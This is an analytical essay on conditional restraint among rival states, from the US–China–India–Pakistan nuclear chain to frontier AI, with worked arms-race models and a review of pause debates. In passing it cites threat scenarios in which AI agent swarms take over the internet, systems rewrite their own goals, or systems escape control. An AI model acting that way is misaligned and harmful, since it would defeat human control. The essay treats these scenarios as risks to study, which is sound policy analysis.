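# Chains of conditional restraint among rival states developing advanced AI

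## What it means for one state's restraint to depend on another's

A chain of conditional restraint forms when one state will limit a weapon or technology only if a second state does the same, and the second state's willingness depends on a third. Scholars know the pattern best from nuclear weapons, where it runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. It may also apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If the United States will slow down only alongside China, and China is also watching other countries, a deal between the two could depend on a country outside the negotiations.

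### The nuclear chain

The fullest account of the nuclear case came out of a 15-month project at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. It was led by Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official for arms control, and W.P.S. Sidhu, a scholar of international security. In 2016 they gathered former officials, retired officers and academics from the four countries for meetings in Beijing, Doha and Washington. One of them was Khalid Kidwai, who had directed Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division for more than 15 years. All the participants spoke in a personal capacity.

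*The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) describes Pakistan as responding to India, India to both Pakistan and China, and China to both India and the United States. It argues that Pakistan is unlikely to constrain its programmes unilaterally without Indian restraint. Unless China shows restraint, India will be very reluctant to limit its own programmes unilaterally, or to accept controls with Pakistan that, in India's view, would narrow its options against China. China, in turn, may continue to resist curbs on its strategic modernisation unless the United States limits the capabilities that concern Beijing.

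The three claims are hedged to different degrees, and the weakest ("may continue to resist") is about the American end of the chain, on which everything further down depends. All three also concern what happens when restraint is missing, so another state's restraint may be necessary but far from sufficient. None of them implies that Indian restraint would produce Pakistani restraint, or that American limits would produce Chinese ones. Nishank Motwani, a security scholar who restated the chain in The Liberal Patriot's *Avoiding a Nuclear Chain Reaction in Asia*, said there is no guarantee that American self-restraint would persuade China, India or Pakistan to follow, and no assurance that Washington or Islamabad would not exploit limits that Beijing or New Delhi placed on themselves.

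The Brookings participants traced how an American decision about missile defence could end up affecting Pakistan, a country the United States does not regard as a threat. China has long kept a fairly small arsenal and relied on an enemy's doubt that a first strike could destroy all of it. American missile defences might stop the few warheads that survived such a strike, and fast long-range conventional weapons might destroy more of them on the ground. So China builds more capable forces, including missiles that carry several warheads each. India, which in 2017 still lacked missiles able to reach all of China from its own south, responds by developing longer-range weapons. Pakistan then faces a better-armed India, because a weapon that a state acquires against one rival also threatens another. In the Pakistani paper for the project, Syed Muhammad Ali argued that India's most advanced missiles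 could be used more effectively against Pakistan than against China.

Matthew Kroenig, who wrote the American paper, maintained that the missile defences were not aimed at the strategic balance with China and would not meaningfully affect it. Zhao Tong, who wrote the Chinese paper, reported that concern about those defences was driving Chinese investment in nuclear forces. The chain can operate whatever the United States intends, as long as Chinese planners disbelieve its assurance.

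The same papers also show that some of these links are weak. Rajesh Rajagopalan, for India, wrote that New Delhi had not responded to Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons or to the pace of its warhead production, because India wants nuclear weapons purely for retaliation. Zhao noted that China had traditionally paid little attention to the nuclear competition between India and Pakistan, though he thought this might change as India's forces improved. He added that China sometimes develops a nuclear technology just to master it, a motive that foreign restraint would not remove. Einhorn and Sidhu listed other obstacles to restraint, including old conflicts, mistrust and domestic pressure. They asked how much links to third countries, rather than these other causes, hold back deals between pairs of states, but their conclusions did not estimate this. They suggested only that restraint by the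 United States and China "might be a necessary precondition" for certain types of restraint by India and Pakistan.

The group's agreed proposals were correspondingly modest. Most of the measures for all four countries were dialogues, notifications and promises not to attack certain targets, and none capped the number of warheads or missiles. The boldest measure was a joint political commitment by seven nuclear powers not to carry out nuclear tests. The group also proposed a bargain between the United States and China alone, in which the United States would not try to negate China's deterrent and China would not seek numerical parity.

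### A network, with the ends left open

The relationships among these states are more tangled than the word "chain" suggests. India and the United States have long worried about China's cooperation with Pakistan. Pakistan worries about American cooperation with India, especially since the US-India civil nuclear deal. India therefore has to worry about both China's own forces and its help to Pakistan, and Indian officials have begun to consider a possible two-front war. If China froze its own arsenal but kept helping Pakistan, India might not be satisfied.

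The list of members is also somewhat arbitrary. Einhorn and Sidhu conceded that Russia might well have been another link. They left it out to keep the project manageable and to avoid the difficulties in US-Russian relations at the time. The participants later suggested inviting Russian experts to any future meetings, and perhaps Japanese and South Korean ones, since alliances also affect nuclear planning. Motwani extended the chain to Russia and North Korea.

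Kroenig wrote that Washington must take steps to defend itself and its allies for as long as North Korea keeps nuclear weapons. If those steps include missile defences, and Chinese planners respond to them, then a North Korean warhead could in principle affect Pakistani planning in four steps, by way of the United States, China and India. Nobody has shown that an effect carries through all four steps, and it presumably weakens at each one. But the example shows why a treaty between two states may be poorly suited to such a chain. Thakur, in *The Nuclear Chain Binding China, India, and Pakistan in a Tight Embrace*, argued that arms control built for pairs of states can neither regulate nor constrain the choices of the other nuclear powers.

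### Links, chains and outsiders

*Renunciation* is a state's decision not to develop a capability, or to stop at an agreed limit. *Conditional restraint* is restraint that a state will keep only while named other states keep theirs. A *link* exists when one state's restraint depends on one other state's behaviour, as Pakistan's does on India's. A *chain* is two or more links joined through a shared state. India is the shared state between China and Pakistan, so Chinese conduct can affect Pakistan even though Pakistan counts China as a partner and does not fear it.

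An *outsider* is a state that is not bound by an agreement but whose conduct could matter to it. The term is relative to a particular agreement. China would be an outsider to a treaty between India and Pakistan, but a party to one it signed with the United States.

One state's restraint may depend on a different kind of behaviour by another. Chinese restraint on warheads, for example, may depend on American missile defences. Einhorn and Sidhu raised a similar question about remedies, asking whether third countries that must take part in a deal between two others should accept the same limits or whether supporting measures would be enough. Equal limits for everyone can fail to give a state what it wants from its rival.

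### Three meanings of "all or nothing"

People who say joint restraint must be all or nothing may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

An agreement is all-or-nothing *in entry* if it binds nobody until every named state has joined. Suppose China, India and Pakistan draft a cap on warheads with such a clause, and Pakistan delays. China and India remain free to exceed the cap, however keen they were to sign. The drafters could instead have let the cap take effect with two members.

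An agreement is all-or-nothing *in continuation* if one party's breach or exit frees all the others. Suppose a cap on warheads has bound China, India and Pakistan for five years when Pakistan leaves. Under such a clause China is free too, although Pakistan's warheads never worried it. A narrower clause could release India alone, but India's new warheads would then be a problem for China. Drafting can slow the spread of a collapse from state to state, but it cannot change which states fear each other.

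The third claim is about what restraint achieves, whatever a treaty says. Restraint is all-or-nothing *in effect* if it achieves nothing unless every capable state restrains itself. Suppose three governments each know a simple recipe for a dangerous weapon and agree not to publish it. Once one of them publishes it, the other two achieve nothing by keeping it secret. A warhead cap is not all-or-nothing in this sense, because if only India and Pakistan kept to one, it would still reduce the maximum destruction of a war between them, whatever China built.

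Restraint can be all-or-nothing in its effect without being all-or-nothing in its rule for entry, and the reverse is also possible. Governments might insist that no state is bound until all have joined, even though partial restraint would do some good, because no one wants to go first. Conversely, restraint might work only if every state takes part, while the treaty lets members join one at a time. The early members would then be restraining themselves before they got any benefit from it. The danger of a single holdout is not enough to show that no state should sign until all do, because early signatures might bring the holdout in.

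### Relative loss and shared danger

A government can have two reasons to care whether another state holds back. *Relative loss* is the harm a state suffers from falling behind a rival. *Shared danger* is harm that the technology does to everyone, whoever builds it. In the nuclear case, participants in the Brookings group believed that all four countries wanted to avoid the shared dangers of nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and accidental use. The countries disagreed about missile defence, which can protect one side while weakening the other's deterrent. India and the United States called it potentially stabilising, while China and Pakistan called it destabilising.

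If a state fears losing ground to rivals, its restraint depends on those particular rivals. Once they stop, it has much less reason to continue, and countries far behind hardly matter. If it fears a shared danger, its restraint depends on everyone who could cause the harm, including friendly states. But a shared danger also gives a state some reason to stop alone, because its own laboratories could cause the harm. That reason is weaker if others would soon cause the same harm anyway. Most governments have both fears, and much of the disagreement about chains is about which fear is stronger.

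### The same question in AI

In plain terms, the question is whether the United States would hold back on frontier AI only if China did, and whether China would in turn look to the United States alone or to other countries as well. (Which other countries belong in the chain is itself in dispute.)

President Donald Trump has come close to stating the American half. In a CBS interview in November 2026, he said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him adding in the same interview, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." His concern is almost entirely about relative loss, and he names only one rival. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports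 that he described the race as one between the United States and China alone. If he is right, each country's restraint depends directly on the other's, and no chain runs through other states.

On 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", or anything that would "control or stifle" AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Chinese restraint might remove one American objection without removing this one, so it would be a mistake to read his remarks as an offer to stop if China stops.

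The Chinese government has not publicly attached a condition of this kind to its own AI development. President Xi Jinping spoke of AI as a shared danger when he told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese officials also have a grievance about relative loss, which concerns chips. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that pacing the technology globally would require cooperation with China, but he also called for continued limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay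 as a plan for containment. In an Associated Press report published as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A Chinese limit might depend on American export policy as much as on American restraint in building AI, just as China's nuclear arsenal depends partly on American missile defence.

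As of 21 November 2026, no treaty limited frontier AI. The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both official statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an interview afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi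 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is because the agreement governs how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to train whatever they like.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, stating that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It did not specify the guardrails, however, and Bessent described no limit on development. Most proposals for such a limit would cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

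There are four competing views of what such a chain makes possible. On the strictest, restraint fails unless every capable state takes part, since a single holdout could cancel the benefit of the others' restraint. Others expect an agreement between the United States and China to be enough, because the two leaders could then bind the remaining states or hold them back. A third group would combine partial, conditional promises, each taking effect once other states had taken specified actions, so that no government had to move alone. Sceptics think the links between states' decisions are weak, and suspect that governments, perhaps including India's and Pakistan's, often cite a third state to excuse what they would have done anyway.

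## How a third state can upset a deal between two: a worked model

A state can wreck an agreement between two others even if neither of them fears that state. Two small models show how. In the first, each state either holds back completely or builds. In the second, each state chooses how much to build and reacts to its neighbours. The numbers in both are invented for illustration.

### Yes-or-no restraint

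The rule compares a state's gain from restraint, such as money saved or a lower chance of war, with the relative loss it would suffer to each feared rival that builds while the state holds back. The state restrains itself if the gain is at least as large as the sum of these losses.

Four states stand in a row, and each fears only its neighbours.

| State | Gain from restraint | Losses if it holds back while a rival builds |
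|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 to B |
| B | 3 | 5 to A, 1 to C |
| C | 2 | 4 to B, 3 to D |
| D | 2 | 5 to C |

An outcome is stable if no state would change its own choice while the others keep theirs. Only three of the sixteen combinations of building and holding back are stable.

In one stable outcome, every state builds, because a state that stopped alone would lose more than it gained. A would lose 5 and gain 2, B would lose 6 and gain 3, C would lose 7 and gain 2, and D would lose 5 and gain 2. Restraint by all four is also stable, because each state keeps its gain and loses nothing. The remaining stable outcome is a deal between A and B alone. A loses nothing because B holds back, and B loses 1 to C but gains 3. C stays out because D is building, and C would lose 3 to D for a gain of 2. D stays out because C is building.

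A and B can keep a deal without C and D, but C and D can't keep one without B, because C would lose 4 to B. B won't hold back unless A does.

Suppose B's loss to C rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. Something like this could happen in the nuclear chain if India's improving forces began to worry China. B will no longer hold back while C builds, because 4 is more than 3. The deal between A and B alone is then no longer stable, and the only stable outcomes left are that all four build or all four hold back.

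Suppose D refuses. By holding back, C would lose 3 for a gain of 2, so it builds. B would then lose 4 for a gain of 3, so it builds too. A would then lose 5 for a gain of 2, so it also builds. D's refusal has destroyed the deal between A and B, though neither of them loses anything to D. Each state builds because restraint is no longer worthwhile, so the deal can collapse even without a treaty clause that frees one party when another leaves.

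A refusal spreads only as long as each state in turn finds its new loss intolerable. If C's loss to D were 2 instead of 3, C would hold back whatever D did, and A, B and C could keep a deal without D. If B's gain were 4, the collapse would stop at B. A deal that survives one outsider may also fail when a second appears, because losses add up. With a gain of 3, B could tolerate losing 2 to C or 2 to a fifth state, but not both.

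### The largest group that can hold

With more states, checking every combination becomes tedious, but there is a quick way to find the largest stable group. Suppose that every state holds back, and strike out any state whose condition fails. Then check the remaining states again, because each departure may add to their losses. Stop when no more states drop out.

In the example, all four states' conditions hold at the start, so all four stay. Suppose that D's gain falls from 2 to −1, so that it will build regardless of what the others do. D drops out in the first round and C in the second. If B's loss to C is 1, the process stops there and A and B remain. If it is 4, B drops out in the third round and A in the fourth, and no state is left.

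If a group of states could hold together by itself, the procedure keeps all its members on the final list, whatever the order of striking. A state's losses can rise but can't fall as the list gets shorter. So while the whole group is still on the list, each member's losses are no higher than they would be inside the group alone. Each member's condition therefore holds, and the procedure never has grounds to strike out the first of them.

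If we instead start with every state building and add any state that is willing to stop, we get the smallest stable group, which in this model is empty. The same fears can therefore support either universal restraint or none, depending on where the states begin. States already in a race can't reach the largest group by each acting alone, and binding conditional promises are one proposed way to get them there.

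### Graded effort

States rarely choose between everything and nothing. They build more or less, and they adjust. The classic model of this comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to write equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, the arms x of one country change over time according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where y is the rival's arms. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly the country responds to its rival. The term ax is "fatigue", the drag that a country's own armaments exert on further growth, and g is a fixed "grievance". The rival has an equation of the same form.

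Efforts settle when their rate of change is zero. If a and g are 1 and k is 0.6, each state's settled effort is 1 plus 0.6 times the combined efforts of its neighbours. For two states that react only to each other, x = 1 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 1 and each settles at 2.5.

A third state joins the two to form a row. Each end state's effort settles at e = 1 + 0.6m, where m is the middle state's effort. The middle state has two neighbours, so m = 1 + 1.2e. Substituting the first equation into the second gives m = 2.2 + 0.72m, so m is about 7.9 and e is about 5.7.

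In a row of four, each outer state's effort settles at o = 1 + 0.6i, and each inner state's at i = 1 + 0.6i + 0.6o. Substituting gives i = 1.6 + 0.96i, so the inner states reach 40 and the outer ones 25. When D joins the row, A's effort rises from 5.7 to 25, although A doesn't react to D directly.

These effects can undo a deal. Suppose that A and B, when they had only each other to worry about, agreed to cap their efforts at 2.5, where they would have stopped anyway. Then C begins to compete with B. Even if A keeps to the cap, B would now like to reach about 4.8. If C accepted the same cap, B would still want 4, because it has two rivals and A has only one, so a uniform limit suits the state in the middle least.

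Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, recalls Samuel Huntington's claim that there has never been a three-sided arms race, only collections of two-sided ones. Zagare doubts this, citing the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan that a treaty ended in 1922. But chains would matter even if Huntington were right, because each state's effort depends on the whole row even though every reaction is between two neighbours.

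### When the race never settles

If the reaction coefficient k is high enough, efforts grow without limit. To find the threshold, suppose every state is somewhat above its settled level. Fatigue reduces each state's excess at a rate equal to that excess, while its neighbours raise it at a rate of k times their own excesses. In a pair with equal excesses, the increase is k times the excess and the reduction is equal to it, so the excess dies away only if k is below 1.

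If the excesses in a row of three states are in the proportions 1, √2, 1, each state's neighbours have a total excess √2 times its own (√2 to 1 for an end state, 2 to √2 for the middle one). Each state therefore receives a push of √2 × k for each unit of its own excess, and the excesses shrink only if k is below 1/√2, or 0.707. In a row of four, the proportions are 1, 1.618, 1.618, 1, and each state's neighbours have a total excess 1.618 times its own (1.618 to 1 for an outer state, 2.618 to 1.618 for an inner one). So k has to be below 1/1.618, or 0.618. No other pattern of disturbance grows faster than these, so if they die away, all others do too.

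| States in the row | Effort of the end states (k = 0.6) | Effort of the inner states (k = 0.6) | Race settles only if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 25 | 40 | 0.618 |

The efforts in the row of four are huge because 0.6 is just under the limit. At 0.65 a pair would settle at about 2.9, and a row of three would still settle, with the middle state near 15. Adding a fourth state at the far end would make efforts grow without bound.

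The limit keeps falling as the row gets longer, but it never drops below 0.5, because no state has more than two neighbours. The limit is lower when every state reacts to every other. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, showed that n identical states in this position settle only if n − 1 times the reaction coefficient is below the fatigue coefficient. With fatigue at 1, the limit is 0.5 for three states and 0.333 for four, and it falls towards zero as more join. With a reaction coefficient of 0.6, a row of three therefore settles, but the race escalates without limit if the two end states also start to fear each other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that each pair among three countries may be stable while the three together are not. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, found an explosive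 race when each of three nations fears that the other two will combine against it. When two are openly allied against the third, the build-up lasts until the weaker side approaches parity.

### Weakening one link

In the row of four at 0.6, cutting the reaction between B and C to 0.1 brings the inner states to about 3.0 and the outer ones to about 2.8. That is close to the 2.5 of two separate pairs, even though the A–B and C–D rivalries are as strong as before. Weakening an end link helps much less. If the reaction between A and B is cut to 0.1 and the other links stay at 0.6, B still reaches about 6.1 and C about 8.2.

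The weak middle link also almost cuts off D's influence on A. Suppose D acquires a new grievance and its starting effort rises by one unit. If every link is 0.6, A's effort eventually rises by about 4.4. If the middle link is 0.1, A's effort rises by only 0.09. With the weak link, D's influence fades at every step along the row. With every link at 0.6, it barely fades, and the extra unit adds about 5.6 to D's own effort, 7.7 to C's, 7.3 to B's and 4.4 to A's.

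These are the levels at which efforts would eventually settle, and settling takes a long time near the limit. After a disturbance, a pair at 0.6 gets halfway back to its settled level in less than two units of time, while the row of four needs about 24. If the unit is a year, efforts would not reach 40 for decades, and the coefficients would probably have changed by then.

### Fragility over time

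A deal has to hold year after year. Suppose each of the three links in the row of four states holds through any given year with probability 0.9, independently of the others. One link survives five years with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and all three survive with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

The chance that the deal between A and B succeeds depends on how much B stands to lose to C. When that loss is 1, the deal needs only the link between A and B, and its chance of success is 59%. When the loss is 4, the deal also needs the links from B to C and from C to D, and its chance falls to 21%.

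The assumption that links fail independently is doubtful, however. Neighbouring links share a state, so a new government in B could break its understandings with A and C in the same month. A war scare or a technical breakthrough could threaten all three links at once. If links tend to fail together, the chain's chance of surviving five years is higher than 21%, and could be as high as a single link's 59%. But a quarrel between C and D might also push B and C closer together. If no two links ever failed in the same year, the chain would break in 30% of years and survive five years only about 17% of the time. A constant 0.9 also makes a four-year-old agreement as likely to fail as a new one, although the older agreement has probably outlasted the period when it was most fragile.

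### Models with only two sides

Models of AI agreements can leave out the rest of the chain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study devices on AI chips that would let states verify or restrict how others use the chips. To find out whether an agreement built on such devices would last, they model, for simplicity, "a two-player game between major powers or blocs".

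In their model, cooperation is worth 1 to each side. A side that cheats starts a race. Winning the race is worth more than 1, while losing is worth nothing, as is a catastrophe that the race might cause. Cheating is worse than cooperating as long as the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the cheater's chance of winning, is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a side would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection makes such good odds very unlikely.

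Suppose a third state keeps building, and cooperation is then worth only 0.8 to each partner. The same calculation now gives a threshold of 0.59 instead of 0.74. If cooperation is worth less than 0.675, cheating is the better choice even when the partner detects it at once and the cheater has only an even chance of winning. These figures leave the rewards of racing unchanged, which overstates the case for cheating, since a third competitor makes winning harder. But they show how an agreement that looks solid between two blocs could fail because of a state that belongs to neither.

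Two blocs of states behave like two players only if each bloc decides as a unit. There is some basis for treating the world as two blocs, because states that fear the same neighbour have a reason to work together, so a row of rivals tends to sort into two camps. In the nuclear chain, the United States cooperates with India, and China with Pakistan. But India isn't bound by an agreement that the United States signs.

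### Testing the assumptions

Both models assume that every state knows what the others gain and fear. In practice governments guess, and they act on the losses they believe they would suffer, as Chinese planners do over American missile defence. Doubt can prevent restraint even when every state would hold back if it were sure of the others. In the four-state example, A gains 2 and would lose 5 if B built, so it will hold back only if it thinks B is at least 60% likely to do the same. C, which could lose 7 in total to its two neighbours, needs to be about 71% sure of each. The states in the middle of a row, on which the others depend most, may therefore be the hardest to reassure.

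No outside authority enforces anything in either model. This does little harm to universal restraint in the yes-or-no model, because that model assumes a state gains nothing by building when all its rivals hold back. The assumption is optimistic, since a state might well want to be the only one with a new weapon.

In Zagare's three-state game, a state does better by building than by holding back, whatever the others do. Each state that holds back creates benefits worth 2, which all three share equally, but loses 1 itself. If all three hold back, each ends up with 1, and if all build, each gets nothing. If two hold back, they get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3. The two are better off with their deal than without it, but either could double its payoff to 2/3 by cheating. In general, a group of m states out of n gains from its own restraint if m is greater than n/r, where r is the total benefit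 from one state's restraint divided by that state's loss. Here r is 2, so two of the three are enough. Adding players seems to reduce cooperation in practice too. Zagare cites experiments in which people cooperated less in three-person versions of this game than in two-person ones, and less still as the number of players grew.

If the two partners manage to trust each other, they can persuade the third state to join by offering it 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by staying out. They would still keep 2/3 each, twice what they had before. Zagare compares this with the Washington Naval Conference, where the United States and Britain let Japan keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. But he calls the conditions for ending such races "generally quite restrictive", because the first pair has to form and last against each partner's own interest.

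Climate treaties pose a similar problem. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a standard model in which at most three countries join a pact to cut emissions, however many there are in the world. The more members there are, the more each has to cut, and the cost of cutting rises faster than the cut itself. A country that leaves saves its entire cost, while the remaining members cut only a little less. The incentives run the opposite way in the yes-or-no model, where each additional state that holds back makes restraint easier for its neighbours. The three-country result is therefore a poor guide to rivals who fear falling behind one another, though it is more useful for states that share a danger and would like others to do the work of reducing it.

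Harstad also describes how larger pacts can hold without a world government. A country that expects its exit to set off others may stay in. A pact of four isn't stable, because one member can leave and the other three will carry on, but a pact of five can be, because anyone who left would expect it to shrink to three. The risk of further exits wouldn't deter D in the four-state example, because D gets nothing from the restraint of A and B. Repeated dealings can also help, if the others will answer a breach by abandoning restraint themselves. In Harstad's simplest case, a country then complies only if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. The less likely others are to detect a breach, the more modest the promises have to be.

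The model assumes that each state reacts to the others in a fixed way. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes stop to think, and Smith reports that most surveys find only limited support for stable reactions in military spending over time. India and Pakistan had looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down afterwards, at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. Some researchers reject the idea of action and reaction altogether and explain arms programmes by domestic interests. Chains are also hard to identify in the data, because two countries whose spending rises together may be reacting to each other, to a third country, or only to their own arms industries.

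Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on arms control, described the competition between the United States, the Soviet Union and China as especially unstable because allegiances shifted. Countries also take time to react. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds this delay to the two-country model and finds that as it grows, the balance can be lost and efforts may then rise and fall in a lasting cycle. Delays would presumably matter at least as much in a chain, where a change at one end has to pass through several governments.

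The model also assumes that each state's reaction follows a straight line. This gives each row a single settled level, so a temporary pause has no lasting effect unless it changes how strongly states react. Smith describes an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with increasing returns can produce several settled levels, in which case arms control might move states from a high level to a low one. Graded effort would then be more like yes-or-no restraint, which can settle at either a good or a bad outcome.

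**Danger that does not depend on how many states build.** In the yes-or-no model, a state's gain from restraint is the same whatever the others do. Of the model's assumptions, this one matters most for frontier AI, where part of the gain would come from avoiding a shared danger that other builders may cause anyway. Take the original numbers, with B's loss to C back at 1, and suppose that the gain consists entirely of avoiding a catastrophe that a single builder is enough to cause. Once D builds, the others gain nothing from restraint. C builds, B then faces a loss of 1 with no gain to offset it, so B builds, and A follows. D's refusal now ends the A–B deal even though B hardly fears C. But if each builder only adds to the danger, so that the gain shrinks in proportion to the number of states building, A and B keep half of their gains when C and D build. B's remaining gain of 1.5 exceeds its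 loss of 1, and the deal stands.

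## The view that restraint must include every capable state or fail

If one developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone, restraint by the rest of the world can only delay it. Meanwhile, every state that holds back loses ground to the one that doesn't. People who believe that frontier AI poses this kind of risk conclude that restraint must include every capable state or fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers, titled their bestselling 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2026, about 150 people protested outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. According to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, one of them, a former software engineer named Zack M. Davis, said that if only Anthropic slows down, its rival OpenAI will take the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China will. He thought that only a treaty could save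 the world.

The number of capable states depends partly on how much a dangerous system costs to build. PauseAI (2024), an international campaign group, warned that costs were falling so fast that developers might eventually train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) also noted that the expense that now keeps many countries out is changing rapidly. If they are right, any list of capable states will soon be out of date.

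### Opposite conclusions

PauseAI thinks a pause in AI development can last only if every country joins, because "we cannot expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage" for long while others carry on. It proposes a treaty, signed by all members of the United Nations, that would ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless developers can guarantee their safety. A new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. Yet the group also wants individual countries, above all the United States, to pause right away without waiting for the others.

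Other campaigners share the aim. The group Pause IA called a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy to demand an international treaty, as Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also holds that a halt must cover all countries. But the San Francisco protesters asked only for a treaty between the United States and China. In a post quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause without making it conditional on other countries.

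McBride and Thierer start from similar facts about costs and rivals but conclude that the United States should not bind itself at all. They argue that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which would use any American limits to catch up or pull ahead. Inspectors could monitor nuclear programmes because the components were scarce, expensive or bulky. Checking AI systems might require deep access to models, data and code, which McBride and Thierer think states and companies are highly unlikely to grant. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen's view that the United States has "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead".

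They also think fears about AI's effects on democracy and weapons of mass destruction are overblown. Anyone who agrees has little reason to want restraint even if every country joined. Someone who fears a catastrophe can't simply adopt their conclusion, because it rests partly on the belief that such fears are overblown.

American officials who reject a slowdown tend to talk only about China. After Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Reuters, relayed by Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

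Universal membership probably would not change Trump's mind. He rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, and a worldwide agreement would be just that. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean that he objects to strict rules no matter how many countries accept them.

Some Chinese experts also reject a slowdown, and their position isn't conditional on American behaviour. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

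Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, agrees with the sceptics that a pause would fail, but he still supports some forms of restraint. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that each government would have to slow down without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. He therefore favours restraints that benefit a state whatever its rivals do. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, since a military whose systems can escalate by themselves endangers itself first. Another is a crisis line between major powers, though this requires the other side's cooperation.

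### Does a holdout justify racing?

Suppose state B knows that another state will build dangerous AI whatever B does. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and B suffers a relative loss of 3 if it holds back and no catastrophe happens. The other state's systems have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they don't, B's own systems, if built, would have a 5% chance of causing one.

If B holds back, its expected loss is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 3, or 51.5. If it builds, the chance of catastrophe rises to 52.5%, and its expected loss is 52.5. B therefore does better by holding back, even though the chance of catastrophe is 50% without its help. If the other state's systems have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, B's expected loss is 90.3 if it holds back and 90.5 if it builds, so it should still hold back.

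B should hold back if its relative loss is smaller than its own added risk multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. Here the loss is 3 and the product is 5, so B should hold back. The danger from the other state doesn't affect this comparison, because B's relative loss and added risk both matter only if the other state hasn't already caused a catastrophe. If the relative loss were 8, B should build. So a holdout can justify racing, but only if B would lose enough by falling behind.

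This changes if either every such system escapes control or none does. B then gains nothing from restraint once another state builds, as in the four-state model when one builder was enough to cause the catastrophe, and the futility argument is correct. But if every such system is certain to escape control, winning the race is worthless too, and the only useful thing B can do is stop the other state. Yudkowsky and Soares's title roughly describes this situation. Campaigners and racers can therefore agree that one holdout defeats restraint and still disagree about what to do, because campaigners think catastrophe much more likely.

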